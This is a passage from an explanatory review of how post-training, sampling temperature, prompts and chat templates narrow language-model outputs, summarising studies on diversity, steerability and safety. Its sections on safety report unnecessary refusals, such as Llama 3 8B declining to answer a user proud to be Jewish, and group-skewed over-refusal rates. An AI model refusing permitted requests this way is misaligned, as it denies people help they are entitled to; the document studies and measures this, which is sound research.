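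A simplified version of their example shows the effect of a moderate temperature. Suppose that two words are equally good at one position, but the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. At a second position, ten acceptable words share 99 per cent of the probability equally, and 990 unacceptable words share the last 1 per cent equally. Raising T from 1 to 2 increases the probability of the less likely good word from 10 to 25 per cent, but it also increases the chance of an unacceptable word at the second position from 1 to 50 per cent. The chance of getting the less likely word and then an acceptable one rises slightly, from 9.9 to 12.5 per cent. If the text has two positions like the second, the same change in temperature lowers the chance of getting the less likely word and then two acceptable ones from 9.8 to 6.3 per cent, and an ordinary answer has hundreds of positions.

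Verine and colleagues got a similar result with Llama 3.1 models on 165 competition programming problems. They measured precision as the success rate with one attempt, and recall as the gain from allowing 100 attempts. As temperature rose, recall improved little or not at all, then fell.

They conclude that developers should train a model for coverage and then lower the temperature when precision matters. With one modified training loss, a model with 1 billion parameters raised its recall on story prompts from 8.9 to 12.6 per cent, while its precision stayed at about 81 per cent. Some of the other modified losses reduced precision much more, and training was sometimes less stable. These experiments used ordinary fine-tuning on examples, not RLHF, but the upper bounds apply to any language model.

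A program can also vary the amount of randomness within an answer. Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, give the example of a word problem in which the model has to write down the price of a pair of cleats. Greedy decoding gives 20 and leads to the correct total of 115. If the program samples 30 instead, the total comes out as 105. They define the sampling risk at a position as

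accuracy with greedy decoding from here on − average accuracy after sampling one token and then decoding greedily

Troshin and colleagues measured this risk on problems with known answers and trained a small classifier to predict it from the network's internal activations. Their selective sampling method takes the likeliest token where the classifier predicts a high risk and samples at the chosen temperature everywhere else. On three sets of mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B balanced accuracy and variety better with selective sampling than with min-p, mainly at temperatures above 0.5. They also found that none of the older methods clearly outperformed the others, which supports Schaeffer and colleagues' criticism of min-p.

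Selective sampling is only a partial remedy. The classifier learns from problems with checkable answers, and stories and advice don't have such answers. The method also doesn't change the model's probabilities, so an alternative that training has almost eliminated remains rare.

### When a model can't choose at random

Temperature should be most useful when a user asks for a random choice, because every option is then acceptable. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested this mainly with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They asked it to choose among a few options with stated probabilities, 200 times per task at T = 1. On all six tasks that called for any variation, it gave the same option in over 94 per cent of calls. When the prompt asked for A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, the model always answered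 A, and when they swapped the percentages, it always answered B. A request for a random whole number from 1 to 100 produced 42 in 78 per cent of calls, and the same request with 42 banned produced 37 in 52 per cent.

Jang and colleagues also found that the logits of the two options in the A-or-B task differed by 14.75 nats, whereas odds of 70 to 30 require a difference of only 0.85. Reaching those odds would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. At T = 2, B would still appear only about once in 1,600 calls. The differences in the other tasks ranged from 3.75 nats to over 16, and even the smallest would need a temperature of about 7. At such temperatures, the model would also start to sample many tokens other than the listed options.

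Sampling settings made little difference on real survey questions either. GPT-4o answered 13 opinion questions in the role of 100 people, and Jang and colleagues compared the results with survey data. They used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities and ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. The distance was 0.49 at T = 0.7 and 0.46 at T = 1.5, and changing top-p moved it by less than 0.01.

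Post-training seems to cause much of the problem. Across five random-choice tasks, three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had average distances of about 0.2 from the requested probabilities. Their instruction-tuned versions had average distances between 0.34 and 0.54. One of the tuned models was a Mistral model whose developers had reportedly used SFT without RLHF. In the OLMo 2 family, the distance grew from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR.

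The base models, but not the tuned ones, had worked examples in their prompts, which could have affected the comparison. Jang and colleagues therefore kept the prompt fixed and gradually added the weight changes from instruction tuning. The distance still grew, from 0.20 to 0.46 for Qwen2.5.

Newer models vary widely in how often they repeat an answer. In 200 requests for a number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47 every time, while GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer, 73, only 11 per cent of the time. Yet when the prompt specified a split of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, GPT-5.4 chose the same option 94.5 per cent of the time. All these models could state the requested distribution accurately, and *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) found that the patterns in such stated distributions persist across temperatures.

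### Safety results at other settings

A model's average refusal rate may change little with temperature while its response to a particular request varies between samples. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request five times at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1). Another language model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For 18 to 28 per cent of requests, depending on the model, the 20 answers did not all get the same label. On average, the label varied for 7.8 per cent of requests among answers at temperature 0 and for 19.4 per cent among answers at temperature 1.

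The answers became less consistent at higher temperatures, but not more harmful overall. Full compliance was lowest at T = 1 (3.0 per cent), though Larsen notes that some answers may have been too incoherent to count as help.

The temperature formula doesn't predict whether lowering the temperature will generally make refusals more or less likely. Suppose that the first token decides whether a model refuses. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises a refusal probability of 0.9 to 0.99, but lowers one of 0.4 to 0.31. Greedy decoding (T = 0) would always refuse in the first case and always comply in the second, so a test at T = 0 can miss the 10 per cent chance of compliance that the first case has at T = 1.

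For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single answer matched the majority label of five answers 98.7 per cent of the time at T = 0 and 90.3 per cent at T = 1. Larsen recommends more samples per request at higher temperatures. Even a correct majority label can miss rare failures. A model that complies with a request 1 per cent of the time will do so about ten times if 1,000 people make that request.

The unstable cases were concentrated where the rules are unclear. For 89 per cent of copyright requests, fewer than 16 of Llama's 20 answers had the same label, but this happened for none of the 15 requests about self-harm. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the share of requests whose labels changed fell from 24.9 to 11.4 per cent across all four models.

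Some of the variation came from the test. Even at T = 0, Qwen 2.5 produced identical text in all five runs for only 18 per cent of requests, probably because of rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic. The judging model also sometimes gave identical answers different labels. Larsen did not test larger models or temperatures above 1, so the size of the effect in current leading systems is unknown.

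## Prompts as constraints: what they can steer and what training has removed

Temperature can only flatten or sharpen the distribution a model already has for a prompt. A different prompt produces a different distribution, so a user who wants a pirate's joke or a contrary opinion can ask for one. How well this works depends on which outputs a prompt can still elicit after post-training.

### Conditioning and reweighting

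Of all the texts that a language model could produce, a prompt leaves only the ones that begin with it. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) writes the probability of an answer y after a prompt x as

P(y | x) = P(xy) / P(x)

Here P(xy) is the probability of the whole text, x followed by y, and P(x) is the probability that a text starts with x. Dividing by P(x) makes the probabilities of the texts that start with x add up to 1.

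Suppose that a base model continues the question about the neighbour's loud music as an advice column 50 per cent of the time, as a list of questions 30 per cent of the time and as an angry thread 20 per cent of the time. A user then adds the heading "Letters to our advice columnist". If that heading appears above the question in one in 10 advice columns, one in 1,000 lists and one in 10,000 threads, the advice column's share rises to 99.4 per cent. For any two kinds of answer A and B,

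odds of A against B with the added text = odds without it × P(added text | A) / P(added text | B)

System prompts, worked examples and assigned roles all change which outputs are likely. For example, if a prompt contains three questions with one-word answers, the model is likely to answer a fourth in one word, because texts that start with such a pattern usually continue it.

Like a prompt, reweighting by reward multiplies the odds of one answer over another, but the factor depends on how the reward model scores each answer, and training stores the result in the weights. A prompt's factor depends on which texts tend to occur together. The prompt does not change the weights, so its effect ends when the context does.

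A finished assistant's outputs depend on both its training and the prompt. The prompt x affects the target distribution, π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z, through both the reference model's probabilities and the reward model's scores. With a small β, the model may give nearly the same answer every time it receives a particular prompt, but still give different answers to different prompts.

### Chat templates

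The chat template, the set of markers that label each turn of a conversation, also acts as a prompt. These markers surround the examples used in post-training, so they strongly favour the kind of answer those examples contain. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, measured how much this reduces variety. They gave five small instruction-tuned models from 2023 and 2024 the same instructions with the full template and with no template, on nine tasks that included stories, explanations and book recommendations.

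Diversity was higher without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. Removing the template doubled the average embedding distance between Llama 3 8B's continuations of a short story, from 0.19 to 0.38. In one test of 1,024 requests for random news, the headlines covered sport, health and politics without the template, but were overwhelmingly about science with it. Replacing the template's markers with meaningless ones, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", restored only part of the diversity. Raising the temperature also increased diversity less with the template.

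Asking for creativity inside the template had inconsistent effects. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it made travel recommendations more varied than they were without the template but cut the entropy of book recommendations from 2.15 to 0.95.

Leaving out the template can also lower accuracy. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on example answers and tested it in different formats. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

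| | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Code (HumanEval) | Factual questions (WebQuestions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26 | 18 | 26 | 9 |
| Fine-tuned and tested with the template | 39 | 31 | 16 | 3 |
| Fine-tuned with the template, tested without | 24 | 16 | 30 | 9 |
| Fine-tuned and tested without the template | 44 | 31 | 13 | 8 |

Without the template, the model fine-tuned with it scored close to the base model on all four tests, so the gains in mathematics and instruction-following disappeared, as did the damage to code and factual recall. Much of what the model learned in fine-tuning seems to have depended on the template's markers.

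Training without any markers kept the gains in mathematics and instruction-following. Yun and colleagues say that it also gave about as much diversity as leaving out the template, but on the two short-story tasks it closed less than a third of the gap. The training examples must therefore account for some of the lost diversity. Although answers were more varied without the template, when a reward model picked the best of up to 32 answers to general questions, the picks were better with it.

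### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues traced part of mode collapse to raters' preference for typical wording and designed a prompt, called verbalized sampling, to get around it.

1. The prompt asks for several answers, usually five, each with a probability. It can ask the model to sample from the full distribution or only from unlikely answers, such as those with a probability below 0.10.
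2. The model writes all the answers and their stated probabilities in one reply.
3. A program draws one answer, either in proportion to the stated probabilities or with equal chances. A user who wants several answers can keep the whole list.

If the model writes a probability of 0.2 next to a joke, the program picks that joke one time in five. The program supplies the randomness, so the method can produce varied jokes even if the model writes the same list every time.

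Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to different prompts collapsing to different modes. A request for one joke about coffee produces the most typical joke, while a request for five produces the most typical list, which contains five different jokes. A request for five with probabilities, they argue, produces an approximation of the distribution the model learned in pretraining. To support this, they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities. Averaged over ten trials, the stated probabilities were only 0.12 nats from the states' frequencies in a large pretraining corpus.

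They tested the method on models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 235B and the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek R1. For poems, stories and jokes, they collected 30 answers per prompt, five at a time. Embedding diversity was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with direct requests. Larger models gained more diversity than smaller ones and lost less quality. Asking the larger models to reason before listing their answers even raised quality, as judged by a Claude model.

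The method also helped when a program drew one answer at a time. In simulated conversations, models played people whom a persuader asked to donate to charity. With verbalized sampling, the amounts they gave were closer to real participants' donations. GPT-4.1 with this prompt did as well as a smaller model the researchers had fine-tuned on the human conversations.

Zhang and colleagues compared verbalized sampling with the diversity of a base model by having the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model write poems at each stage of its training. The base model's diversity score was 45.4 per cent. With direct requests, the score fell to 20.8 per cent after SFT and 10.8 per cent after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at about 30 per cent throughout. After DPO, verbalized sampling retained 66.8 per cent of the base model's diversity, still a third short, while direct requests retained 23.8 per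 cent. These results come from one task and one model family.

### What asking for several answers can't recover

In verbalized sampling, asking for probabilities may contribute less than asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 92.8 per cent of the possible answers with the plain request and 87.2 per cent when it also had to state probabilities. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters covered 92.4 and 93.8 per cent, respectively. The human ratings collected by Zhang and colleagues are mixed on this point. On a scale from 1 to 4, raters gave the variety of jokes 1.83 for direct requests, 2.93 for plain lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. The probabilities made more difference for poems, which were rated 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39.

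Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reproduce stated distributions. When the model gave a list of answers, it came within a total variation distance of 0.03 on average, whether or not the list included probabilities. All eight prompts that asked for one answer per call stayed at 0.43 or above. The researchers tried feedback on earlier answers, a warning about the bias, examples and step-by-step reasoning. They also gave the model an algorithm for sampling, but it needed a random number, which the model couldn't produce.

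The same contrast appeared with real opinion surveys. When the whole distribution of answers was requested at once, the result was 0.22 from the survey results, while a distribution built from the single answers of 100 simulated people was 0.46 away. Changing the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona between calls reduced the second distance to 0.36. Changing spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. This supports the idea that each meaningful variation of a prompt leads the model to its own fixed answer, and that a program can get variety by varying the prompt. But Jang and colleagues acknowledge that these remedies do not fix the underlying fault.

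Researchers disagree about whether prompting solves the problem of uniform answers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) criticises the earlier claim that models' answers stay largely uniform despite changes made at the time of use. That claim rested on the failure of min-p sampling to increase diversity, which may show only that min-p is a poor way to increase it. Prompting, by contrast, reliably raised embedding diversity. But this doesn't establish that the additional answers are good or that they match the variety of a base model.

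*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison with base models directly, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. Each model wrote stories that began "Once upon a time", and another model labelled each story's main character, location, genre and five other features. The paper measured diversity by the entropy of these labels. Asking for ideas before the story, or for several stories at once, raised the entropy but never to the base model's level.

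The gap also grew with model size, as larger base models wrote more varied stories while larger instruction-tuned models generally wrote less varied ones. Springer and colleagues suggest that larger models fit the narrow post-training examples more closely. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that larger models gain more from verbalized sampling, because a model that has lost more variety has more to recover. Springer and colleagues tested only lists without probabilities, so the full verbalized sampling method might have come closer.

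*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) did test the full method, on questions with many correct answers. The researchers replaced some layers of a post-trained model with the corresponding layers of its base model, and gave the original and modified models the same verbalized-sampling prompt. The modified model gave more varied answers in all three model families, and its precision stayed high. Changing the weights thus brought out correct answers that the prompt alone had not. This fits the conclusion Karouzos and colleagues drew from their test of suppressed reasoning in Olmo 3, that the narrowing is in the weights.

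### Training towards one side of a disagreement

A user who wants a particular view doesn't need varied answers by default, as long as the model adopts that view when asked. A vegan, for instance, can put up with an assistant that usually suggests meat dishes if it suggests vegan ones on request. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training that narrows a model's usual answers also weakens its ability to adopt a requested view. They call the narrowing "default collapse", meaning that answers to neutral prompts concentrate on one perspective, and the weakened ability "steerability loss".

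The odds formula shows why one can happen without the other. Suppose training has reduced the odds of a minority view to 1 in 10,000 under a neutral prompt. An explicit instruction that multiplies these odds by a million would make the model express the view 99 per cent of the time. If training also reduces the instruction's effect to a factor of 1,000, the model would express the view only 9 per cent of the time.

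The experiment used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question has two reasonable answers, which correspond to opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions.

| Dimension | One side | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Question authority | Defer to leaders |
| Individualism | Put the group first | Put personal choice first |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Keep plans flexible | Settle plans in advance |
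| Achievement | Value care and quality of life | Value competition and success |
| Long-term orientation | Favour nearer-term outcomes | Favour future benefits |
| Indulgence | Restrain enjoyment | Enjoy life freely |

Dierking and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model towards each side of each dimension, which gave 12 runs per model and setting. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. The training questions were all multiple-choice. The researchers held out every question about work and family and a third of the questions on other topics. They counted a question as steerable only if the model chose the requested side under each of two opposite instructions.

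Under SFT, the models' default answers shifted first, moving to the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Llama 3.1 was steerable on 88 per cent of questions before training, 27 per cent after 48 updates and 0.9 per cent at the end of training, after more than 1,300 updates. By then it chose the trained side regardless of the instruction. The results for work and family were almost the same, although neither topic appeared in the training questions.

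In free text the loss was smaller and came later. Another language model rated Llama's written answers from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. Llama's default answers moved from 4.0 to 6.1, towards the trained side. When instructed to take the opposite side, Llama scored 6.3 for compliance before training and 5.1 afterwards, so it still leaned towards the requested view. It could often argue for a position that it would no longer select from two options. GPT-4.1 mini remained easy to steer in free text for most of its training and became less so only at the last two checkpoints.

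The difference between default collapse and loss of steerability was clearest with DPO. Default collapse was nearly complete at every β, but steerability stayed above 80 per cent at β = 2 and fell below 25 per cent at β = 0.05. With RLHF, the final model chose the trained side on 52 per cent of questions at β = 0.2, 69 per cent at 0.05 and 90 per cent at 0.02. Steerability declined at every β, and faster when β was small.

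The RLHF figures are less reliable than the SFT ones. Many of the trained models put less than 40 per cent of their probability on the two answer letters, so the multiple-choice test compared the answers using only that share. In free text, the runs with a β of 0.1 ended less steerable than those with a β of 0.001, the opposite of the expected order. In the six SFT runs where the letters kept at least 80 per cent of the probability, steerability was just as low.

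They also varied how much the simulated raters agreed. At β = 0.001, a 75 per cent majority produced about as much default collapse as a unanimous one (93 and 92 per cent), and a 55 per cent majority still produced 70 per cent. The reward model trained on the 75 per cent majority matched the majority's preference on almost every question, so the minority's view had largely disappeared before RL began.

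### Cannot recognise or will not comply

A model that fails to give the collectivist answer on request might be unable to tell which answer is collectivist, or it might identify the answer and still not give it. To separate these possibilities, Dierking and colleagues wrote a second prompt that differed from the steering prompt only in its task. It described one side of the dimension and asked which of the two answers expressed it. They counted a question as recognised if the model matched the right answer to each side. If the model recognises the answers but cannot be steered, this indicates that it will not comply. If it fails at both, this suggests that it cannot recognise the answer.

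Most steering failures were failures of recognition. In the SFT runs on Llama 3.1, recognition fell from 76 to 11 per cent, and steerability fell roughly in step with it. Steering rarely succeeded on questions where recognition failed. Recognition succeeded but compliance failed on only a small share of questions.

The researchers then trained the final Llama models further on recognition questions alone, with correct answers for both sides and no steering instructions. Recognition rose to 94 per cent and steerability to 95 per cent, while the models still chose the trained side by default on 90 per cent of questions. The improvement carried over to work, family and free text. The extra training had side effects in some runs. One model lost most of its trained default, and another gave valid free-text answers only 21 per cent of the time.

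"Cannot recognise" may be too strong. After SFT, a model shown two such options has learned to pick the one on the trained side, and may do so whatever the question is. It would then fail the recognition test while still knowing what collectivism is. The free-text results suggest this, since the model could still argue for the other side, and so does the repair, which took only a few updates. Dierking and colleagues caution that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so training on one may have directly improved performance on the other. They don't claim that lost recognition causes lost steerability.

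A second experiment, with 719 political survey questions, further weakens the link between recognition and steerability. SFT towards the majority view of either very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans reduced steerability from 46 to 31 per cent, but recognition rose from 13 to 33 per cent. Recognition training again raised steerability, this time to 66 per cent, with the default at 90 per cent.

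These experiments trained models on a single one-sided value, which no developer would do with a commercial assistant, but released models show a milder version of the effect. Dierking and colleagues cite Sorensen and others, who found that instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models across a broad set of tasks.

### Which losses a prompt can reverse

A prompt can reverse default collapse as long as the model still responds to instructions. The models trained with DPO at β = 2 almost always took the trained side under a neutral prompt, but one sentence in the prompt usually changed that. This helps only users who know what to ask for. A developer who wants the model to give several views without being asked has to change the system prompt or the training, for example through stance-distribution matching, which Dierking and colleagues also propose.

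When training has weakened a model's response to an instruction, rewording the request does not reliably help, because the new wording depends on the same weakened response. Changing the format may still help, as it did when the Llama models wrote freely instead of choosing between two letters. In the multiple-choice format, only further training restored the ability.

Lost variety falls between these cases because prompts can recover only part of it. Asking for a list can bring out answers that asking for a single answer almost never produces, and a program can then choose among them at random, which the model fails to do when told to "pick one at random". But the list contains only what the trained model is still likely to write. Springer and colleagues' stories and the restored layers both indicate that base models can produce other good answers that current prompts don't bring out, and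 a user can't tell from the list alone that these are missing.

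## Reducing harm while keeping diversity

Prompts recover only part of the variety that post-training removes. In principle, post-training could remove only the harmful answers and keep all the others in their original relative proportions. A short calculation shows how small a change this would be.

### What a perfect filter costs

Suppose that a developer had a filter that recognised every harmful answer to a prompt. Let b(y) be 1 if answer y is harmless and 0 if it is harmful, and let h be the total probability that the reference model gives to harmful answers. Deleting those answers and rescaling the rest gives

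π_f(y) = π_ref(y) b(y) / (1 − h)

Each harmless answer becomes more probable by the same factor, 1/(1 − h), so the harmless answers keep their ratios. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor:

KL(π_f ‖ π_ref) = −ln(1 − h)

In the four-joke example, h is 0.1 and the filtered model is 0.105 nats from the reference model. The three remaining jokes have probabilities of 0.444, 0.333 and 0.222. A model that always output the first joke would be just as inoffensive, but it would be 0.92 nats from the reference model. Korbak and colleagues propose the same filter for banning swear words, although their paper swaps the two values of b.

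No other way of removing all the harm costs less. For any distribution π that gives harmful answers no probability,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = KL(π ‖ π_f) − ln(1 − h)

The first term on the right can't be negative, and it measures how far a model has moved beyond what removing harm requires. For the four jokes at β = 0.1, the target distribution is 0.47 nats from the reference model. Removing the offensive joke accounts for 0.105 nats, and the other 0.365 come from ranking the three harmless jokes.

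The KL penalty for filtering is small even when a prompt usually gets harmful answers. If a reference model answers a prompt harmfully 99 times in 100, the filtered model's KL divergence from it is 4.6 nats, which at β = 0.05 subtracts 0.23 points of reward. Filtering can also make answers more varied. Suppose the reference model gives one insult with probability 0.9 and ten harmless answers with probability 0.01 each. Removing the insult leaves ten equally likely answers and raises the entropy from 0.56 to 2.30 nats.

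RLHF could come very close to this filter if the reward were 1 for a harmless answer and 0 for a harmful one. With a β of 0.05, the target distribution would then divide the odds of a harmful answer by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million.

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) sorts the uses of language models by how much variety they need, and says that safety requires outputs to converge while creative uses reward divergence. This is right for requests where a refusal is almost the only harmless answer. But if a user asks for a joke or a story, safety only requires that no answer be harmful, and the harmless answers can differ in any way.

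### Why training misses the filter

A reward model has to score answers for usefulness as well as harmlessness, so it also ranks harmless answers against each other. When β is small, slight differences in score become large differences in probability in the target distribution.

Helpfulness and harmlessness can also conflict within the reward model. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models trained for helpfulness, for harmlessness and for both. Those trained for helpfulness did better on safety tests in which the right response was to answer, while those trained for harmlessness did better on adversarial tests that penalise answers which look helpful but are imprecise or misleading. Models trained for both aims did not consistently match those trained for one. In 2022, Anthropic researchers had found a similar conflict, in which a reward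 model trained mainly on one of the two qualities did worse than chance at judging the other. Training on both kinds of data largely solved this, so the 2026 result concerns the smaller conflict that remains.

Harm also depends on context, so a filter has to assess the answer together with the prompt. If a tenant asks how to get around a lease rule that forbids all visitors, whether helping is harmful depends on whether the rule deserves to be enforced. *Blind Refusal* (2026) uses its title for cases in which a model declines to help without regard to whether the rule is just, the authority legitimate or the application fair. Most tests of unnecessary refusal miss such cases because they use plainly harmless prompts, such as questions with an alarming figure of speech.

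Real filters make mistakes too. A filter that deletes 99 per cent of harmful answers and, by mistake, 5 per cent of harmless ones would cut the share of harmful answers from 10 per cent to about 0.12 per cent. If only one answer in 1,000 were harmful to begin with, 98 per cent of the answers it deleted would be harmless.

Such mistakes may fall more heavily on some kinds of harmless answers than on others. If they were spread evenly, they would hardly affect variety. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* cites evidence that reward models trained for safety penalise non-standard dialects such as African American English. If the 5 per cent of harmless answers that a filter deletes are all the answers in one dialect, that dialect disappears from the model's output, while the average error rate still looks acceptable.

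### Measured harm and unnecessary refusals

OpenAI reported in 2022 that InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful answer. The advantage disappeared without that request, so it depended on both the training and the prompt. In the same year, Anthropic had people try to get harmful answers from models of several sizes. This was harder with larger RLHF models than with smaller ones, while Anthropic's other models showed no such trend.

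More recently, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, an audit of 21 openly available models, mostly from 2023 and 2024. They collected over 7 million answers to four sets of prompts at a temperature of zero. Two of the audited models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, also labelled each answer as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses. The harmful compliance rate is the share of toxic prompts that it answers unsafely. The table gives both rates for five models on OR-Bench, which includes many harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones.

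| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen 2.5 has low rates of both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals, so a model can give few harmful answers without refusing many requests unnecessarily. Airavata, an Indian model, has high rates of both. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03.

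*Blind Refusal* cites a 2025 study that seems to contradict this. The study found a rank correlation of 0.89 between safety score and over-refusal rate across 32 leading models. The two results may differ partly because of what they count as safe. Al Hasan and Biswas count an answer that engages with a toxic prompt without doing harm. If a safety score instead counts only refusals, a model that refuses readily will do well on it and badly on over-refusal. A few extreme models can also hide a pattern among the rest. In the table, DeepSeek-R1 and Airavata pull the correlation in opposite directions. It is therefore safer to conclude that a model can have low rates of both errors than that the two rates are unrelated.

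The figures for unsafe answers are also less certain than those for refusals. The two judging models largely agreed on which harmless prompts a model had refused, but differed substantially on which answers were harmful.

Unnecessary refusals were more common when prompts mentioned certain groups. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3 per cent of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5 per cent of those that mentioned Latinos, compared with 8.6 per cent overall. When a user wrote of being proud to be Jewish, Llama 3 8B declined to respond on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory. Airavata gave unsafe answers to 9 per cent of toxic prompts about people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any group in the audit. A filter that reacts to the name of a group can therefore block harmless talk about some people and still let through abuse of others.

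Refusal habits were more alike within model families than between them. For example, from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 8B, unnecessary refusals on one test rose from 6.6 to 8.6 per cent, and unsafe answers stayed below 0.12 per cent. Al Hasan and Biswas infer that post-training shapes these habits more than a model's architecture or size does. Their explanation is plausible, but few generations of each family were available, and the differences between families were not statistically significant.

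The audit compares finished models with one another, so it can't show how much harm post-training removed from any of them. It doesn't measure output diversity either.

### Did safety training cause the loss of variety?

In *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, Mohammadi (2024) presents the loss of variety as a drawback of making models less biased and toxic. He compared the base version of Llama 2 7B with the chat version, which Meta had trained with SFT and RLHF, at a temperature of 1. In the first of three experiments, each version generated 100 fictional customers, with names, ages, nationalities and personality types, and their reviews of a coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch. The chat model's customers and reviews were more repetitive.

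Next, each version completed the phrase "Grace Hopper was" 200 times. The chat model's completions fell into a few clusters of meaning, while the base model's were spread out. When Mohammadi changed the chat model's text partway through, the model returned to one of its usual accounts. He likens these accounts to attractor states, which a physical system returns to after a push. In the third experiment, each version wrote a backstory for a start-up's chief executive. The base model's next-token probabilities had higher entropy than the chat model's, although Mohammadi calculated entropy from only the five most likely tokens at each step.

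None of the three experiments measured toxicity. Mohammadi relied on earlier research for the reduction in harm, so his own results show only the loss of variety. In Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, the tuned version of Llama 2 7B rarely gave unsafe answers, but without the base model's rate, we can't tell how much of this was due to post-training. Comparing the base and tuned models also measures the effect of all post-training, most of which aimed at helpfulness and format.

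Research on narrowed opinions suggests that much of the lost diversity is unrelated to safety. Dierking and colleagues used everyday dilemmas that had no harmful answer, so h was zero and a perfect filter would have changed nothing. Training still narrowed the models' default answers to one side. However, *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* cites a study in which methods that improved safety also reduced demographic and cultural diversity. This shows that current methods can cause both effects together, but not that improving safety requires reducing diversity.

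### Rewards that favour variety

If the loss of diversity is largely avoidable, a different training method should be able to prevent some of it. Researchers have proposed several such methods and report that they increase diversity, usually with little or no drop in quality. However, none of the main evaluations of the six methods described below measures how often the retrained model gives harmful answers.

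GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward so that the target distribution gives all good answers the same probability. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), follows from the formula for the ratio of two answers' probabilities. A program picks an anchor z, which is a good answer that the reference model already favours, and gives every other good answer y the reward

r′(y) = r(z) + β ln [π_ref(z) / π_ref(y)]

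The added term makes up for y's lower probability under the reference model. Suppose any joke that scores at least 0.8 counts as good, and the first joke is the anchor. At β = 0.1, the second joke's reward rises from 0.8 to 1.03 and the third's from 0.8 to 1.07. Each of the three then has a probability of one third in the target, whereas under the unmodified rewards the first joke had 86 per cent. The offensive joke keeps its score of −2 and has a probability close to zero.

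GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA increases diversity with no loss of quality on language tasks, with and without automatic checks, and in a model that designs molecules. MARA depends heavily on how accurately good answers are identified. Suppose a reward model wrongly scores a harmful answer above the threshold, and the reference model gives that answer a probability of one in 1,000. Under ordinary RLHF, the answer would stay rare even if it scored as high as the best one, but MARA's target would make it as likely as each good answer.

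*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, a training method that rewards an answer for differing from others to the same prompt. DARLING draws eight answers per prompt during training, and a classifier identifies which of them mean the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. DARLING multiplies this share by the answer's quality score and trains the model with GRPO on the product.

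The table compares DARLING with ordinary GRPO on general prompts. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as the judge and an adjustment for length. The number of distinct answers comes from NoveltyBench, a set of prompts that allow many good answers.

| Model | Win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, starting point | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| with ordinary GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
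| with DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, starting point | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| with ordinary GRPO | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| with DARLING | 80.4% | 4.26 |

When a user asked for one shop that sells leather wallets, the original 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" all four times. After training with DARLING, it named Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, with a different reason the second time. On competition mathematics, DARLING raised both first-attempt accuracy and success over many attempts. Li and colleagues think that rewarding variety makes a model explore more during training and so find better answers. Both Llama models had already been through Meta's post-training, so the results don't show how close DARLING comes to a base model's variety.

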